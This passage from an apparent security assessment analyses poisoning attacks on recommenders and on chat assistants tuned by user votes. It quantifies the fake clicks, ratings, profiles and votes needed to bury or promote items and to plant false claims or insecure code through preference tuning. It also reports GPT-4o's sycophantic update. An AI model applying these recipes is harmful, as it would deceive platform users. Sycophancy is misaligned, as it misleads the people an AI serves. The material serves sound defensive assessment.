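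The attacker needs to know how many times the learner has shown a rival, because the attack on that rival begins after a set number. The attacker also needs the current averages of the rival and the target, which determine the size of the attack. Anyone can get this information from a restaurant app that displays ratings and how many there are. A news page doesn't normally publish its click rates, so an outsider would have to guess them.

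### The two headlines with fake visitors

Each time a fake user is shown A and doesn't click, A's average falls and its bonus shrinks. Once the page stops showing A, only the slow growth of that bonus can bring it back. Promoting B instead would take about 100,000 false clicks over a million rounds, because genuine readers' responses keep diluting them.

Suppose A has had g genuine showings, a tenth of which led to clicks, and the attacker adds n false showings without a click. A stays hidden until round T if its score is still no higher than B's at that point. The smallest n that achieves this satisfies

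0.1g/(g + n) + 1.5√(log T/(g + n)) = 0.08 + 1.5√(log T/T)

In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues give a general version of this formula for an attacker who adds all the false records before launch. For a million rounds, n is 4,376 if A has had 100 genuine showings and 6,258 if it has had 2,000. These figures assume B's recorded rate stays close to 0.08. Without that assumption, about 5,000 false showings would be enough if A has had 100 genuine ones, because UCB's bonus almost always keeps B's score above its true rate.

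Thompson sampling needs a separate estimate because it never rules an item out completely. The last column of the table gives the number of false showings needed to reduce A's chance of being shown to the next reader to one in a million, once the learner has estimated B's rate accurately.

| Genuine showings of A so far | False showings to hide A from UCB | A's recorded click rate afterwards under UCB | False showings to hide A from Thompson sampling |
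|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,200 | 0 | 165 |
| 100 | 4,400 | 0.002 | 320 |
| 1,000 | 5,400 | 0.016 | 930 |
| 2,000 | 6,300 | 0.024 | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 0.047 | 4,400 |
| 100,000 | 41,000 | 0.071 | 31,000 |

Under UCB, early data give a headline only limited protection. Going from 100 to 2,000 genuine showings raises the number of false showings needed by only 43%. Most of the 4,400 false showings serve to shrink A's bonus, since 25 would be enough to bring A's average down to B's. Genuine history makes a large difference only once it reaches many thousands of showings. Under Thompson sampling, the same increase from 100 to 2,000 more than quadruples the number of false showings needed.

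Thompson sampling looks much weaker than UCB here, but that is partly because this version of UCB has a very large bonus. The bonus makes A harder to suppress, and it also reduces the page's clicks when nobody is attacking it.

The recorded rates in the third column affect how easily the attack can be detected. A headline with little history ends up with almost no recorded clicks, which is easy to notice. A headline with 100,000 genuine showings takes far more false records to bury, but its recorded rate ends at 0.071, which could be mistaken for a story losing readers' interest.

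Fake visitors need so many more events than an intruder because the intruder benefits from genuine readers who don't click. An intruder who erases A's clicks can let the page show A to about 4,240 genuine readers. Nine in ten of them don't click, so the intruder has to alter only the records of the tenth who do. An outsider has to use fake visitors to supply nearly all of the views without a click.

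Zeng and colleagues also measure attack cost by the sum of distances from the true averages, which hides this difference. Each false no-click on A is 0.10 from its true rate, so 4,376 of them add up to about 438, almost the same as for 424 erased clicks. The number of records is more useful to an operator who wants to know how many accounts or visits an attack takes.

Attacks on star ratings take far fewer fake users. Suppose the target restaurant averages 4.0 stars and its rival 4.4, and the app runs UCB on ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. If the rival has 20 genuine ratings, about 75 false one-star ratings will keep it below the target for a million rounds. If it has 400, the attacker needs about 240. Here an ordinary amount of history does protect the rival, because a few dozen ratings are enough to shrink UCB's exploration bonus.

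An unpopular target requires more false records here too. By the formulas in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, once B's click rate falls below about 0.04, the attack that needs the fewest false records combines false failures for A with false clicks on B. If genuine readers never clicked on B, keeping it on the page for a million rounds would take between 50,000 and 60,000 false records, roughly two-thirds of them clicks on B.

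### What the theorems and the experiments cover

Zeng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of false records for each rival grows only like log T, as does the number of times UCB still picks that rival. Both still grow like log T when the attacker has to add the records in small batches. The attacker adds each new batch before the rival can regain its place, so no genuine reader sees the rival between batches. A daily limit on ratings per item would therefore slow this attack without necessarily increasing the number of ratings it takes.

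These theorems apply to clicks less widely than they seem to. They require the lowest possible reward to be below the target's average by a margin that allows for the error in estimating an average from a single observation. With rewards of 0 or 1 and the standard value of σ, that margin is more than 3, but a click rate can't exceed 1. The team points out that for UCB the condition needs to hold only at the moment of the attack. At 95% confidence, that becomes possible for headline B after about 7,000 showings. The theorem for Thompson sampling has a similar condition that 0-or-1 rewards can't meet, and the paper offers no relaxed version of it. As the table shows, a learner can still be vulnerable when these sufficient conditions aren't met.

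The test on real data used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In each of 20 runs, the team drew ten films, converted their ratings into likes and dislikes, and generated rewards at each film's average rate. The target was the least popular film. Over a million rounds, UCB chose it 99.68% of the time, whether the attacker added the false records all at once or at most ten at a time. Nearly all of the remaining 0.32% came before the attack began, when the learner showed each of the nine rivals 346 times. The learner never showed a rival again once the attacker had added the first false records against it.

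The attack depended on timing. When the team added the same false records at random moments, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time. The attack adds just enough records to outweigh a few hundred genuine showings, but most randomly timed records arrive after a popular film has collected far more. An operator therefore can't tell a harmless set of false records from one that controls the page just by counting them.

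This experiment doesn't show how many fake users such an attack would take, because it reports the attack's size as a sum of distances and doesn't give the lowest reward the attacker could use. In a synthetic test of Thompson sampling with ten options, an average of 17.65 false records led the learner to choose the target 99.99% of the time. But these rewards were continuous numbers that typically varied by only 0.05, so a single record carried far more information than a click does. The result therefore doesn't show that 18 fake visitors could take over a news page.

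### When genuine feedback keeps arriving

An item that the platform has stopped recommending may still get some genuine responses, since people also find restaurants by searching for them or walking past. Zeng and colleagues note that this unprompted feedback dilutes the false records. If it grows in proportion to traffic, the number of false records the attacker needs may too.

Suppose 1% of readers reach headline A through a search box and click on it at the usual rate. Over a million rounds, A gets 10,000 genuine showings even while the main page hides it, so the attacker needs about 11,000 false showings instead of 4,400.

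One defence is for the platform to learn only from responses to items it has recommended, which prevents fake users from choosing which item to rate. But this also discards genuine responses that could correct a false record. A restaurant app might do better to keep ratings from people who found a restaurant themselves, provided it can confirm that they ate there.

Deliberate experiments also bring in genuine responses. If the page runs epsilon-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1, it shows A to 5% of readers regardless of A's average, or about 50,000 in a million. To hold A's average at 0.08, the attacker has to add one false failure for every four genuine showings, or about 12,500 in all. But the attack starts working sooner because epsilon-greedy has no bonus to overcome. With 100 genuine showings, 26 false ones are enough to put A behind.

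### How people click on a ranked list

Most platforms show several items at once, so the learner has to infer which ones a user looked at. It does this with a click model, an assumption about how people read the list and when they click.

The cascade model assumes that a reader starts at the top, clicks on the first attractive item and stops. Each item has an attraction probability, the chance that someone who looks at it will click. If the first three items have probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃, the chance of a click on the third is

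(1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × w₃

The position-based model assumes instead that a reader looks at each position with a fixed probability, usually lower further down the page, and may click on several items. The chance of a click on an item in position i is

pᵢ × w

where pᵢ is the probability that the reader looks at that position and w is the item's attraction probability.

A false click has different effects under these two models. Suppose a page lists A above B and a fake user clicks on B. A cascade learner treats this as a visitor looking at A and rejecting it, so it records a failure for A and a success for B. If the fake user clicks on A instead, the learner records nothing about B. Golrezaei and colleagues use such false failures to show that a few fake users can defeat ordinary ranking methods.

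A position-based learner does not use the click on B to estimate A's attraction. One version, PBM-UCB, estimates B's attraction by dividing the clicks on B by the number of times readers probably looked at it. A false click therefore raises the estimate more in a position that readers look at less often. If readers look at the second position half the time, 1,000 showings there count as 500 looks. Ten false clicks then raise B's estimate by 0.02, compared with 0.01 if readers always looked at that position.

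In both models, a visit without a click counts against every item listed, so one fake visitor to a page with three slots can lower the scores of three items at once.

### Attacks on learners that rank

Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir knew of only two earlier studies when they wrote about attacks on such learners in 2025. In the first, by Jinhang Zuo and others (2023), the attacker could get a target item into nearly every list by altering few rewards, but had to see every reader's response and do heavy computation in each round. In the second, by Zichen Wang and others, the attacker manipulates the feedback for a while and then stops. This works on learners that permanently eliminate items that do badly, but not on UCB learners, which can try such items again.

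*Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) describes an attack that needs no access to other users' feedback. The attackers are ordinary visitors who see the list on their own screens. At first they click on nothing, so the learner works through the whole catalogue and records failures for every item until all the bonuses are small. In a second, much shorter phase, they click only on the items they want to promote, and then they leave. The promoted items now have higher scores than everything else, and genuine readers click on them often enough to keep their scores highest.

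The attack keeps working after the attackers stop because of its first phase. If the attackers clicked on the target items from the beginning, those items would fill the list and the rivals would hardly appear. The rivals would then keep their large bonuses, return to the page later and get clicks from real users.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the number of false visits needs to grow only like log T, for one cascade learner (CascadeUCB1) and one position-based learner (PBM-UCB). With high probability, the target items then appear in all but about log T of the T rounds, and the learner's regret grows linearly. For the cascade learner, the first phase lasts roughly

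L × α × log T / (K × w²)

visits, where L is the number of items in the catalogue, K is the number of slots, α sets the size of the learner's bonus, and w is a number slightly below the attraction probability of the least attractive item to be promoted.

Two tests each ran for 500,000 rounds, using ten MovieLens films and a page with three slots. The films' attraction probabilities ranged from 0.082 to 0.336. The attackers promoted the fourth, seventh and tenth most attractive films against the cascade learner, and the three least attractive against the position-based learner. They controlled the first 11,265 rounds (2.3%) of the cascade test and the first 12,811 (2.6%) of the position-based test. In both tests, the learner then recommended the target films most of the time.

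| Attack | Manipulations, cascade learner | Clicks lost | Manipulations, position-based learner | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,200 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Click on targets from the start, then stop | 11,265 | 15,100 | 12,811 | 21,500 |
| Zuo and others, who see all feedback | 2,927 | 145,700 | 3,432 | 198,900 |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 11,265 | 147,300 | 12,811 | 192,200 |

The best list of three films would have brought the cascade learner about 279,000 clicks, and the page lost more than half of them to the attack. The simpler attack used as many false visits and did about a tenth of the damage. Hiding feedback from outsiders seems to have made the attack about four times as large without preventing it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the comparison unfair, however, because Zuo's attacker has much more information.

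The paper presents the attack as a way for a group of ordinary people to promote unattractive but socially valuable content. That is hard to reconcile with the simulation, in which readers lose half the results they would have clicked on. The Deezer fans who rearranged their playlists did far less harm to other listeners.

The two-headline page is a special case with one slot. If fake visitors can respond only to the headline they are shown, the same formulas give a total of about 10,100 fake visits, all before the first genuine reader arrives. That is more than twice as many as when the attacker can choose the item. The attack needs even more fake visitors if they arrive steadily among genuine ones. Even if they always click on B and never on A, they have to make up about 2% of all visitors, or 20,000 in a million, just to make the two recorded click rates equal. An operator that rejects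 responses to items it did not display can therefore expect this attack to require considerably more fake visits.

### How well the assumptions fit a real platform

**Control of every early round** is the least realistic assumption in the observation-free attack. In the cascade test, the proof requires every film's score to fall below 0.08 in the first phase. A third of the genuine users who look at the most attractive film click on it, so its average can't fall below 0.08 unless more than three-quarters of the users looking at it are fake. An established site that switches on a new learner will have many genuine visitors from the start, but a newly opened site, or a new section with its own learner, may have almost none.

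Zeng and colleagues' attack avoids this weakness by waiting for genuine data before it begins, but it relies on being able to respond to any item.

Both attacks benefit from **a small, fixed catalogue**. The first phase lengthens in proportion to the number of items, so with 1,000 films instead of ten it would last about a million rounds, twice as long as the whole experiment. In the fake data injection model, the attacker must add separate false records for each rival. New items also arrive with large bonuses and no false history. If someone added a film with an attraction probability of 0.2 after the attack, the cascade learner would try it and, because it did well, give it one of the three slots, but the good films already in the catalogue would stay suppressed. That suppression matters much less on a news site, where stories soon disappear anyway, than in a shop.

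**A learner that accepts everything** makes both attacks appear to need fewer false records than they would against a filter. If a platform discards nine in ten false records, the attacker has to send ten times as many to get the same number through. Even a crude check could expose the observation-free attack, whose first phase in the cascade test consists of 10,260 consecutive visits without a click. Any list drawn from those ten films should get a click from at least 23% of genuine visitors, so the chance of 100 visits without one is about one in 500 billion. An operator would probably suspect that the click logging had broken. The owner of a new site, though, would have no normal click rate for comparison and might conclude that nobody liked the films.

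Checks on individual headlines would also increase the number of false visits needed to bury A. To avoid a long run without clicks, fake visitors could click on A about half as often as genuine readers do. With 100 genuine showings, the attacker would then need about 24,700 false visits instead of 4,400.

Retraining may remove the false records or preserve them. A learner that retrains on its entire log learns them again every time. One that uses only the last week's data forgets them after a week. A then has no recent showings, so the page tries it again as if it were a new headline, and the attacker has to repeat the attack each week. However, forgetting old data also makes a learner easier to mislead in the short term. Neither paper tests a learner that filters its data, forgets old data or receives new items, so an operator would have to measure these effects on a copy of its own system.

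Restarting a learner from an empty history is riskier than retraining it, because every item becomes new at once and the first few thousand responses again have a large influence. An operator can avoid this by starting the new learner on past interactions, provided it first checks them for planted records.

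## Assessing personalised recommenders

A news page that keeps one average for each headline needs no information about its readers, but a personalised recommender has to estimate what each person would like. Each person rates only a small part of the catalogue, so the recommender fills the gaps using the behaviour of similar people and the records of similar items. A false rating from a fake user can therefore change the recommendations of customers who have no connection to that user.

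### Two fake profiles in a small rating table

Collaborative filtering recommends to one person what people with similar histories liked. Suppose six customers of the restaurant app have rated five restaurants from one to five stars.

| | Noodle bar | Pizzeria | Curry house | Taqueria | Steakhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | – |
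| Dev | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Ella | 2 | 5 | 1 | – | 4 |
| Finn | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Ana hasn't tried the taqueria or the steakhouse, so the app has to predict her rating for each. A simple method compares her with every other customer on the restaurants they have both rated:

similarity = 1 / (1 + average difference in stars)

Ben differs from Ana by one star on one restaurant in three, so his similarity is 0.75. Chloe and Finn each get 0.5, and Dev and Ella get 0.25. The app then averages the other customers' ratings, weighted by similarity:

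- taqueria: (0.75 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 4) / 2 = 3.9
- steakhouse: (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.75 = 3.0

Both restaurants have a plain average of 3.5, but the customers most like Ana prefer the taqueria, so the app recommends that.

Now the steakhouse's owner creates two accounts. Each gives the first three restaurants the same ratings as Ana and gives the steakhouse five stars. Their similarity to Ana is 1, so they raise her predicted rating for the steakhouse to 4.1 and make it her top recommendation. One such account would have raised it only to 3.7, and two accounts with Dev's tastes only to 3.4.

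Most of the fake accounts' influence over Ana thus comes from their harmless-looking ratings of other restaurants. The accounts also affect Chloe, whom the owner wasn't targeting. Her tastes are fairly close to Ana's, and her predicted rating for the steakhouse rises from 3.3 to 4.0.

The attack requires more fake accounts when the app has more customers. If the app had ten customers like each of the other five, the owner would need 14 fake accounts to change Ana's recommendation. However, many systems use only the few customers most similar to Ana. Two fake accounts that copied her ratings exactly would then be among those few, however many customers the app had, unless others matched her just as closely.

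Matrix factorisation, another common method, gives each person and each item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying them in pairs:

predicted rating = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

The p's describe the person and the q's describe the item. The software picks all of them at once to fit the known ratings. A false five-star rating for the steakhouse changes its q's, and therefore its predicted rating for every customer.

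*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers usually treat the design of fake profiles as two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is to train the platform's model on genuine and fake data together. The outer problem is to find the fake data that makes the trained model favour the target most. An attacker who lacks the platform's model can solve both problems on a substitute model and hope that the profiles also work on the real one.

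The usual measure of success is the hit rate at K, where K is the length of the recommendation list. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, define it as

hit rate at K = genuine users with the target in their top K / genuine users who have not yet tried the target

In the restaurant example with K = 1, the attack raises the steakhouse's hit rate from 50% to 100%. Only Ana and Chloe haven't tried the steakhouse, and it was already the only restaurant left to recommend to Chloe. A hit rate therefore needs to be compared with its value before the attack. Papers also use "hit rate" for ordinary accuracy, the share of users whose real next choice appears in their top K.

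### Altered rewards and altered descriptions

A contextual bandit picks an item based on a description of the visitor, such as past clicks coded as numbers. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues studied an attacker who sits between the user and a website that runs such a learner in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020). The attacker changes the reward whenever the learner picks anything except a target item, and adds no fake users. One version of the attack replaces that reward with random noise around zero. The other lowers it just enough to make the chosen item look worse than the target for that visitor.

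Each simulation lasted a million rounds. The table gives the share of rounds in which the learner chose the target, for simulated visitors based on MovieLens film ratings.

| Learner | No attack | Rewards lowered as needed | Rewards replaced with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 2.5% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 3.0% | 99.0% | 84.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.3% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
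| Exp4 | 1.8% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Personalisation gave little protection, since nearly every visitor got the same item regardless of their description. Exp4 learns which of several advisers to follow, and its result depends partly on the test's set-up, in which one adviser always recommended the target. The proof for Exp4 also requires an adviser that favours the target nearly all the time, which a platform may not have.

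Garcelon and colleagues admit that such an attacker may be rare, because sites usually protect these channels with authentication and encryption. They also consider malware on one person's computer that changes the browsing history or cookies the site reads. The learner receives a false description of that person but genuine rewards. It attributes the person's reactions to the wrong kind of visitor, which can distort its estimates for visitors who do fit the description.

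In the tests, the infected visitor was one of 100 who visited equally often, and the target was the item that visitor would like least. LinUCB almost never chose it without an attack. An attack that searched fully for the smallest effective change succeeded 88% of the time on artificial data and almost always on MovieLens and on Jester, a collection of joke ratings. A faster, approximate search succeeded 98% of the time on Jester but only 4% on MovieLens. Against Thompson sampling, the team had only an approximate method, which succeeded 80% of the time on Jester and 6% on MovieLens.

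This attack requires access to all of the learner's internal estimates. No false description can put the target first if some rival gets a higher LinUCB score for every possible description. This geometric limit is much like the one for catalogues that resist redirection. An operator can make the attack harder by building descriptions from its own records instead of cookies.

### Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning

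Some recommenders use reinforcement learning to maximise reward over a whole session instead of only the next click. *PARL* (2024) describes an attack on these recommenders that uses fake users. The attack searches for fake user records that raise the target item's ranking while leaving other items' rankings unchanged, so that the rest of the list looks normal. It also orders each fake user's items to resemble genuine browsing, because these recommenders learn from sequences.

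In experiments on three real-world datasets, the attack in *PARL* raised the hit ratio and was harder to detect than earlier methods. The paper defines the hit ratio as the share of recommendations that lead to a click, purchase or similar action. This depends on how users respond, so the result isn't comparable with a hit rate at K. The result supports the claim that outsiders can manipulate such a recommender, but an operator can't use it to estimate how many fake users its own system would withstand. The code is public, so an operator could run it on a copy of its recommender.

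*PoisonRec* (2020) uses reinforcement learning to train an attack program, which tries different sequences of fake clicks and learns which ones get the target recommended more often. The program works without information about the type of recommender, but it needs repeated feedback on what the platform recommends.

### Recommenders that read text

Many newer recommenders learn from written reviews as well as star ratings. Yang and colleagues mislead these systems by attaching generated reviews to fake ratings. Their earlier method used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and the reviews contained factual errors and repeated phrases. They report that fake profiles written with newer models promote the target more effectively and are harder to detect. A filter that looks for clumsy writing will therefore miss more fake reviews than before.

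Other systems give a language model a customer's history as text and ask it to predict the next purchase. Earlier attacks on these systems often assumed that the attacker could read the platform's instructions to the model, or even edit them. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that require neither. The attacker sees part of the customers' purchase data, asks the system for a limited number of recommendations, and uses both to train an imitation of it. The attacker then rewrites the target item's text and adds a small number of fake users. Unpopular items still gained exposure in the experiments, so a platform can't rely on secret instructions for protection.

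### Agents whose likes shape their own feed

AI agents now run some people's social media accounts, and their likes influence what the platform shows them next. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, tested whether planted posts could exploit this. In their simulated platform, each post gets a score for each user:

score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five posts liked)

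The attacker plants some posts that match the user's profile closely and others that match it less and less. Suppose a planted post has a profile similarity of 0.72 and an ordinary post has 0.80. If the agent has just liked several planted posts, the planted post's average similarity to recent likes might be 0.95 and the ordinary post's 0.70. The planted post then scores 1.40 and the ordinary one 1.36.

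The drift has a limit, because even a post identical to all the recent likes can only double its profile similarity. Under simplified assumptions, the lowest profile similarity that can still reach the feed is

s / (2 − s²)

where s is the profile similarity of the ordinary post at the cut-off for selection. This gives 0.59 if s is 0.8, and 0.76 if s is 0.9. A platform with many closely matching posts therefore leaves the attacker less room.

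The simulation used 50 user profiles, six language models as agents, and no fake users. For each profile, the team planted 200 posts among 2,000 ordinary ones. In each of 400 rounds, the platform drew ten posts at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Posts from the least relevant planted group first filled half the feed after about 180 to 250 rounds on average, depending on the model. (For GPT-5.4-nano, the paper gives both 209 and 185 rounds for the same settings.) Between 48 and 68 planted posts reached the top 100 only because of the like score, as they were not similar enough to the profile.

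The feeds drifted even though the GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek v4 pro agents liked the planted posts about as often as ordinary ones.

Two details make the role of the gradual chain less certain. When Xing and colleagues planted only the least relevant group, 40 of the 50 users still received at least one of its posts, and adding intermediate groups raised that to all 50. The simulation also removes each post the agent has liked, which uses up the best matches and may account for some of the drift.

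The rewards in this attack are real likes, each the agent's own response to a post, so a filter for false likes would find nothing. An operator could instead reduce the weight of recent likes, since increasing that weight made the less relevant posts appear sooner.

### Memories that pass from one customer to another

In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked systems in which a language model plays every customer and every item, each with a written memory. After a customer chooses an item, the model rewrites both memories to reflect the choice. The item's new memory influences what the system recommends to other customers, much as the fake ratings influenced Chloe's predictions.

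To trace this influence, the team wrote a distinctive claim into the memory of one invented customer, who took part in a single round and then left. By the end of the fifth round, phrases from the claim had appeared in the memories of 38% of the 100 other customers, compared with 2% without the invented customer. The claim was expressed in the final memories of 34% of customers who shared an item with the invented one, compared with 7% of those more than two steps away.

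An outsider can't write directly into a platform's memory, so the main experiment gave the attacker less power. The attacker could edit the target's description and run five fake users alongside 100 genuine ones, with at most six interactions each. The experiment measured the share of genuine customers with the target in their top 20. The table compares the attack with the most effective of ten earlier methods in each case, using Amazon data on CDs and films.

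| Victim system | Data | Best earlier attack | Virus Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCF | CDs | 9.1% | 37.4% |
| AgentSEQ | CDs | 7.1% | 46.5% |
| AgentRAG | CDs | 38.0% | 54.5% |
| AgentCF | Films | 15.0% | 24.0% |
| AgentSEQ | Films | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| AgentRAG | Films | 23.0% | 38.0% |

All three systems use the customer's recent memory and the items' memories. AgentSEQ also uses the memories of items the customer chose before, and AgentRAG retrieves older notes about the customer's tastes.

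These percentages are less impressive than they look because each system ranked only 100 items per customer. If the target was always one of them, as the definition of exposure implies, a random order would put it in the top 20 for 20% of customers. With only 100 customers, the 24% for AgentCF on films is too close to that to be clear evidence of an effect. Hao and colleagues report no exposure figure for the target without an attack, so the gain from the attack is unknown.

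The victim systems were also weak. On the CD data without an attack, they ranked the customer's real next purchase in the top 20 for only 25% to 27% of customers, compared with 20% for a random order. A recommender that models its customers' tastes more accurately might be harder to mislead, but this experiment can't show whether it would be.

### How far offline experiments carry over

It is much easier for an attacker to get an item ranked highly among 100 items than in a whole catalogue. The full CD dataset has 73,713 items. An item that beats four-fifths of them would come about 20th among 100 chosen at random, but about 14,700th in the full catalogue. Real platforms usually pick a few hundred candidates before ranking them in detail, so an attack also has to get the target item chosen as a candidate.

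Simulated users behave as the experimenter's model predicts, whereas real visitors get bored, come back in a different mood, or click by accident. In the MovieLens tests of Garcelon and colleagues, a visitor's reaction to a film was a linear function of fitted features plus a little noise, which is what LinUCB assumes.

**The attacker's assumed knowledge** is often unrealistic too. Of the 13 earlier attacks that Yang and colleagues compare, ten require the complete table of who rated what. One of the other three, the false co-visit attack that worked on live websites, needs only the recommendation lists that sites publish. However, they argue that impractical attacks can make recommenders look safer than they are, because an attack designed for one model may fail on others where a more adaptable one would succeed.

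The simulations rarely include **account checks**. Five fake users are 5% of 100 customers, but 5% of the 112,395 customers in the full CD dataset would be about 5,600 accounts. Verifying that many by phone would cost only about $670 at the Cambridge index's average price for Amazon. But if the platform learned from purchases, each account would also have to buy things, and the platform might close many of them before they had any effect. When Hao and colleagues kept five fake users but increased customers from 100 to 500, the target's exposure fell.

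**One-off retraining** leaves out the customers' response. A typical experiment trains the recommender once on the poisoned data and measures the result. On a real platform, Ana would visit the steakhouse and rate it. If she gave it two stars, the app's prediction for the next customer with her exact tastes would drop from 4.1 to 3.6, and the taqueria would rank first again. If she gave it four, the false recommendation would remain. Hao and colleagues did continue for 20 rounds without new fake interactions, and the target's advantage shrank but did not disappear.

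Some findings hold across several models. Garcelon and colleagues redirected all four learners they tested by altering rewards, on both real datasets and on artificial data. In all six of Hao and colleagues' tests, rewriting the target item's description and carefully choosing the fake users' interactions worked better together than either did alone. Overall accuracy changed little in most of the same tests, so an operator shouldn't expect a drop in accuracy to reveal a promoted item.

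The size of the effect depends much more on the set-up. When Hao and colleagues used LLaMA-3 instead of GPT-4o to write the target's description, exposure fell to between 14% and 17% in all six tests. When they removed the items' memories, exposure fell to between 15% and 28% on the CD data.

An operator can get more relevant figures by adding fake profiles to a copy of its own data. It should rank the full catalogue, record the promoted item's hit rate before the attack, and repeat the test with several items, because some may be much easier to promote than others. It should also retrain the recommender on the copy several times, with favourable and unfavourable responses to the promoted item, to see how long the effect lasts.

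## Assessing chat assistants that learn from user votes

A recommender picks from an existing catalogue, but a chat assistant writes a new answer to each prompt. The user can vote on that answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some companies use these votes for preference tuning, which further trains a language model on judgements of which answers people prefer. A fake user has more freedom here than on the news page, because choosing the prompt influences which answers there are to vote on.

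### From a vote to a changed model

A language model doesn't keep an average reward for each answer. It gives every possible answer a probability, and preference tuning shifts those probabilities. One common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, an answer the user preferred and an answer she rejected. A platform can collect pairs by showing two answers side by side, or by matching an answer that got a thumbs-up with one to the same prompt that got a thumbs-down. The software scores each answer:

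score = β × log(probability now / probability before tuning)

It then calculates how likely the recorded preference is:

1 / (1 + e^−(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer))

Training changes the model to make the recorded preferences more likely. At the start both scores are 0, so the result is 50%. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one raises the result to 53.5%. Another method, KTO, doesn't need pairs of answers. It makes answers with a thumbs-up more probable and answers with a thumbs-down less probable.

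A third approach is to train a separate reward model to predict votes, then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart reactions that people leave on its chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart, so the team raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. Relative to an answer without a heart, this gave each heart about 110 times the weight it had in the raw log, and it would do the same for a false heart. An operator should therefore compare the number of false votes with the number of genuine votes, not with the number of messages. A million messages bring about 1,000 genuine hearts, so 200 false ones would make up a sixth of the total.

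Meta combined the predicted hearts with two other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, both based on paid annotators' judgements. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than a version that ignored them. It also became noticeably more bubbly. When Han and colleagues optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began to repeat affectionate farewells, which fits their observation that people often leave a heart to end a conversation.

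Meta's training run took one to two days. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, turns its users' behaviour into reward signals and produces a new version every five hours. That leaves much less time to inspect votes before they take effect.

### What a few hundred false votes did

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the assistant's answers. The attacker can use prompts that make the assistant give a false answer some of the time, and then vote for that answer. The assistant must not give the false answer every time, because then the votes would change the model little.

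Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with some checks on a second model of similar size. The team tuned it with KTO on 2,000 votes, 200 of them poisoned. Some poisoned votes favoured claims that an invented animal exists, some false financial news, and others code that skips a standard security check when it connects to a website. The team then asked the model ordinary questions that did not use the attacker's wording.

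| What the votes supported | Multiple-choice questions | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | False option chosen 5% of the time before, 65% after | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% after | Insecure in 60% of solutions |

The false claims about the animal and the news therefore spread to new questions only when the question offered the false answer. They did not appear in free answers even with 2,000 poisoned votes out of 5,000, but with 5,000 out of 10,000 they appeared in 16% of them. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to promote because the model could already write it, so the votes only had to change which version it tended to write. The result on code is the most worrying for an operator, since people normally ask an assistant to write code without offering it two versions.

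The team also tested whether ordinary votes would dilute the poisoned ones. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false option 73% of the time. The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, probably because a vote on a recipe doesn't contradict a false claim about the stock market. On the news page, by contrast, every genuine click on headline A is evidence against the false records about A.

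The effect was much weaker with DPO, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in free answers. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, which is hard to reconcile with the 65% in the table. The DPO result does show that the problem isn't confined to one training method, but an operator can't assume that the effect will be the same size with another method.

### How far the experiment resembles a commercial system

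The experiment reproduces the basic weakness of a system that trains on unfiltered votes, but it leaves out much of what a large company does. A script assembled the training examples and assigned every vote. In a separate check, prompted models gave the false answers between 43% and 68% of the time. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and took less than an hour on one processor. The ordinary votes came from a public data set, and training used no other reward.

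Invented facts are probably harder to plant in Meta's system, because its votes train the reward model, not the assistant directly. The assistant writes four answers to each training prompt and learns from the one that the reward model scores highest. If none of the four mentions the invented animal, training cannot reinforce it. This protection is weaker for insecure code, which an assistant may write even without poisoned votes. It is also weaker if the training prompts include the attacker's own, which could happen because Meta took some of them from real conversations.

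Han and colleagues tried to filter out votes that penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, but the filter helped only slightly, so they kept hostile votes in the data and relied on the safety reward instead. That reward penalises harmful answers, but there is no obvious reason it would penalise a polite, false statement about an animal.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best evidence that votes can affect a production model comes from a mistake by OpenAI, not an attack. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been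 limiting flattery.

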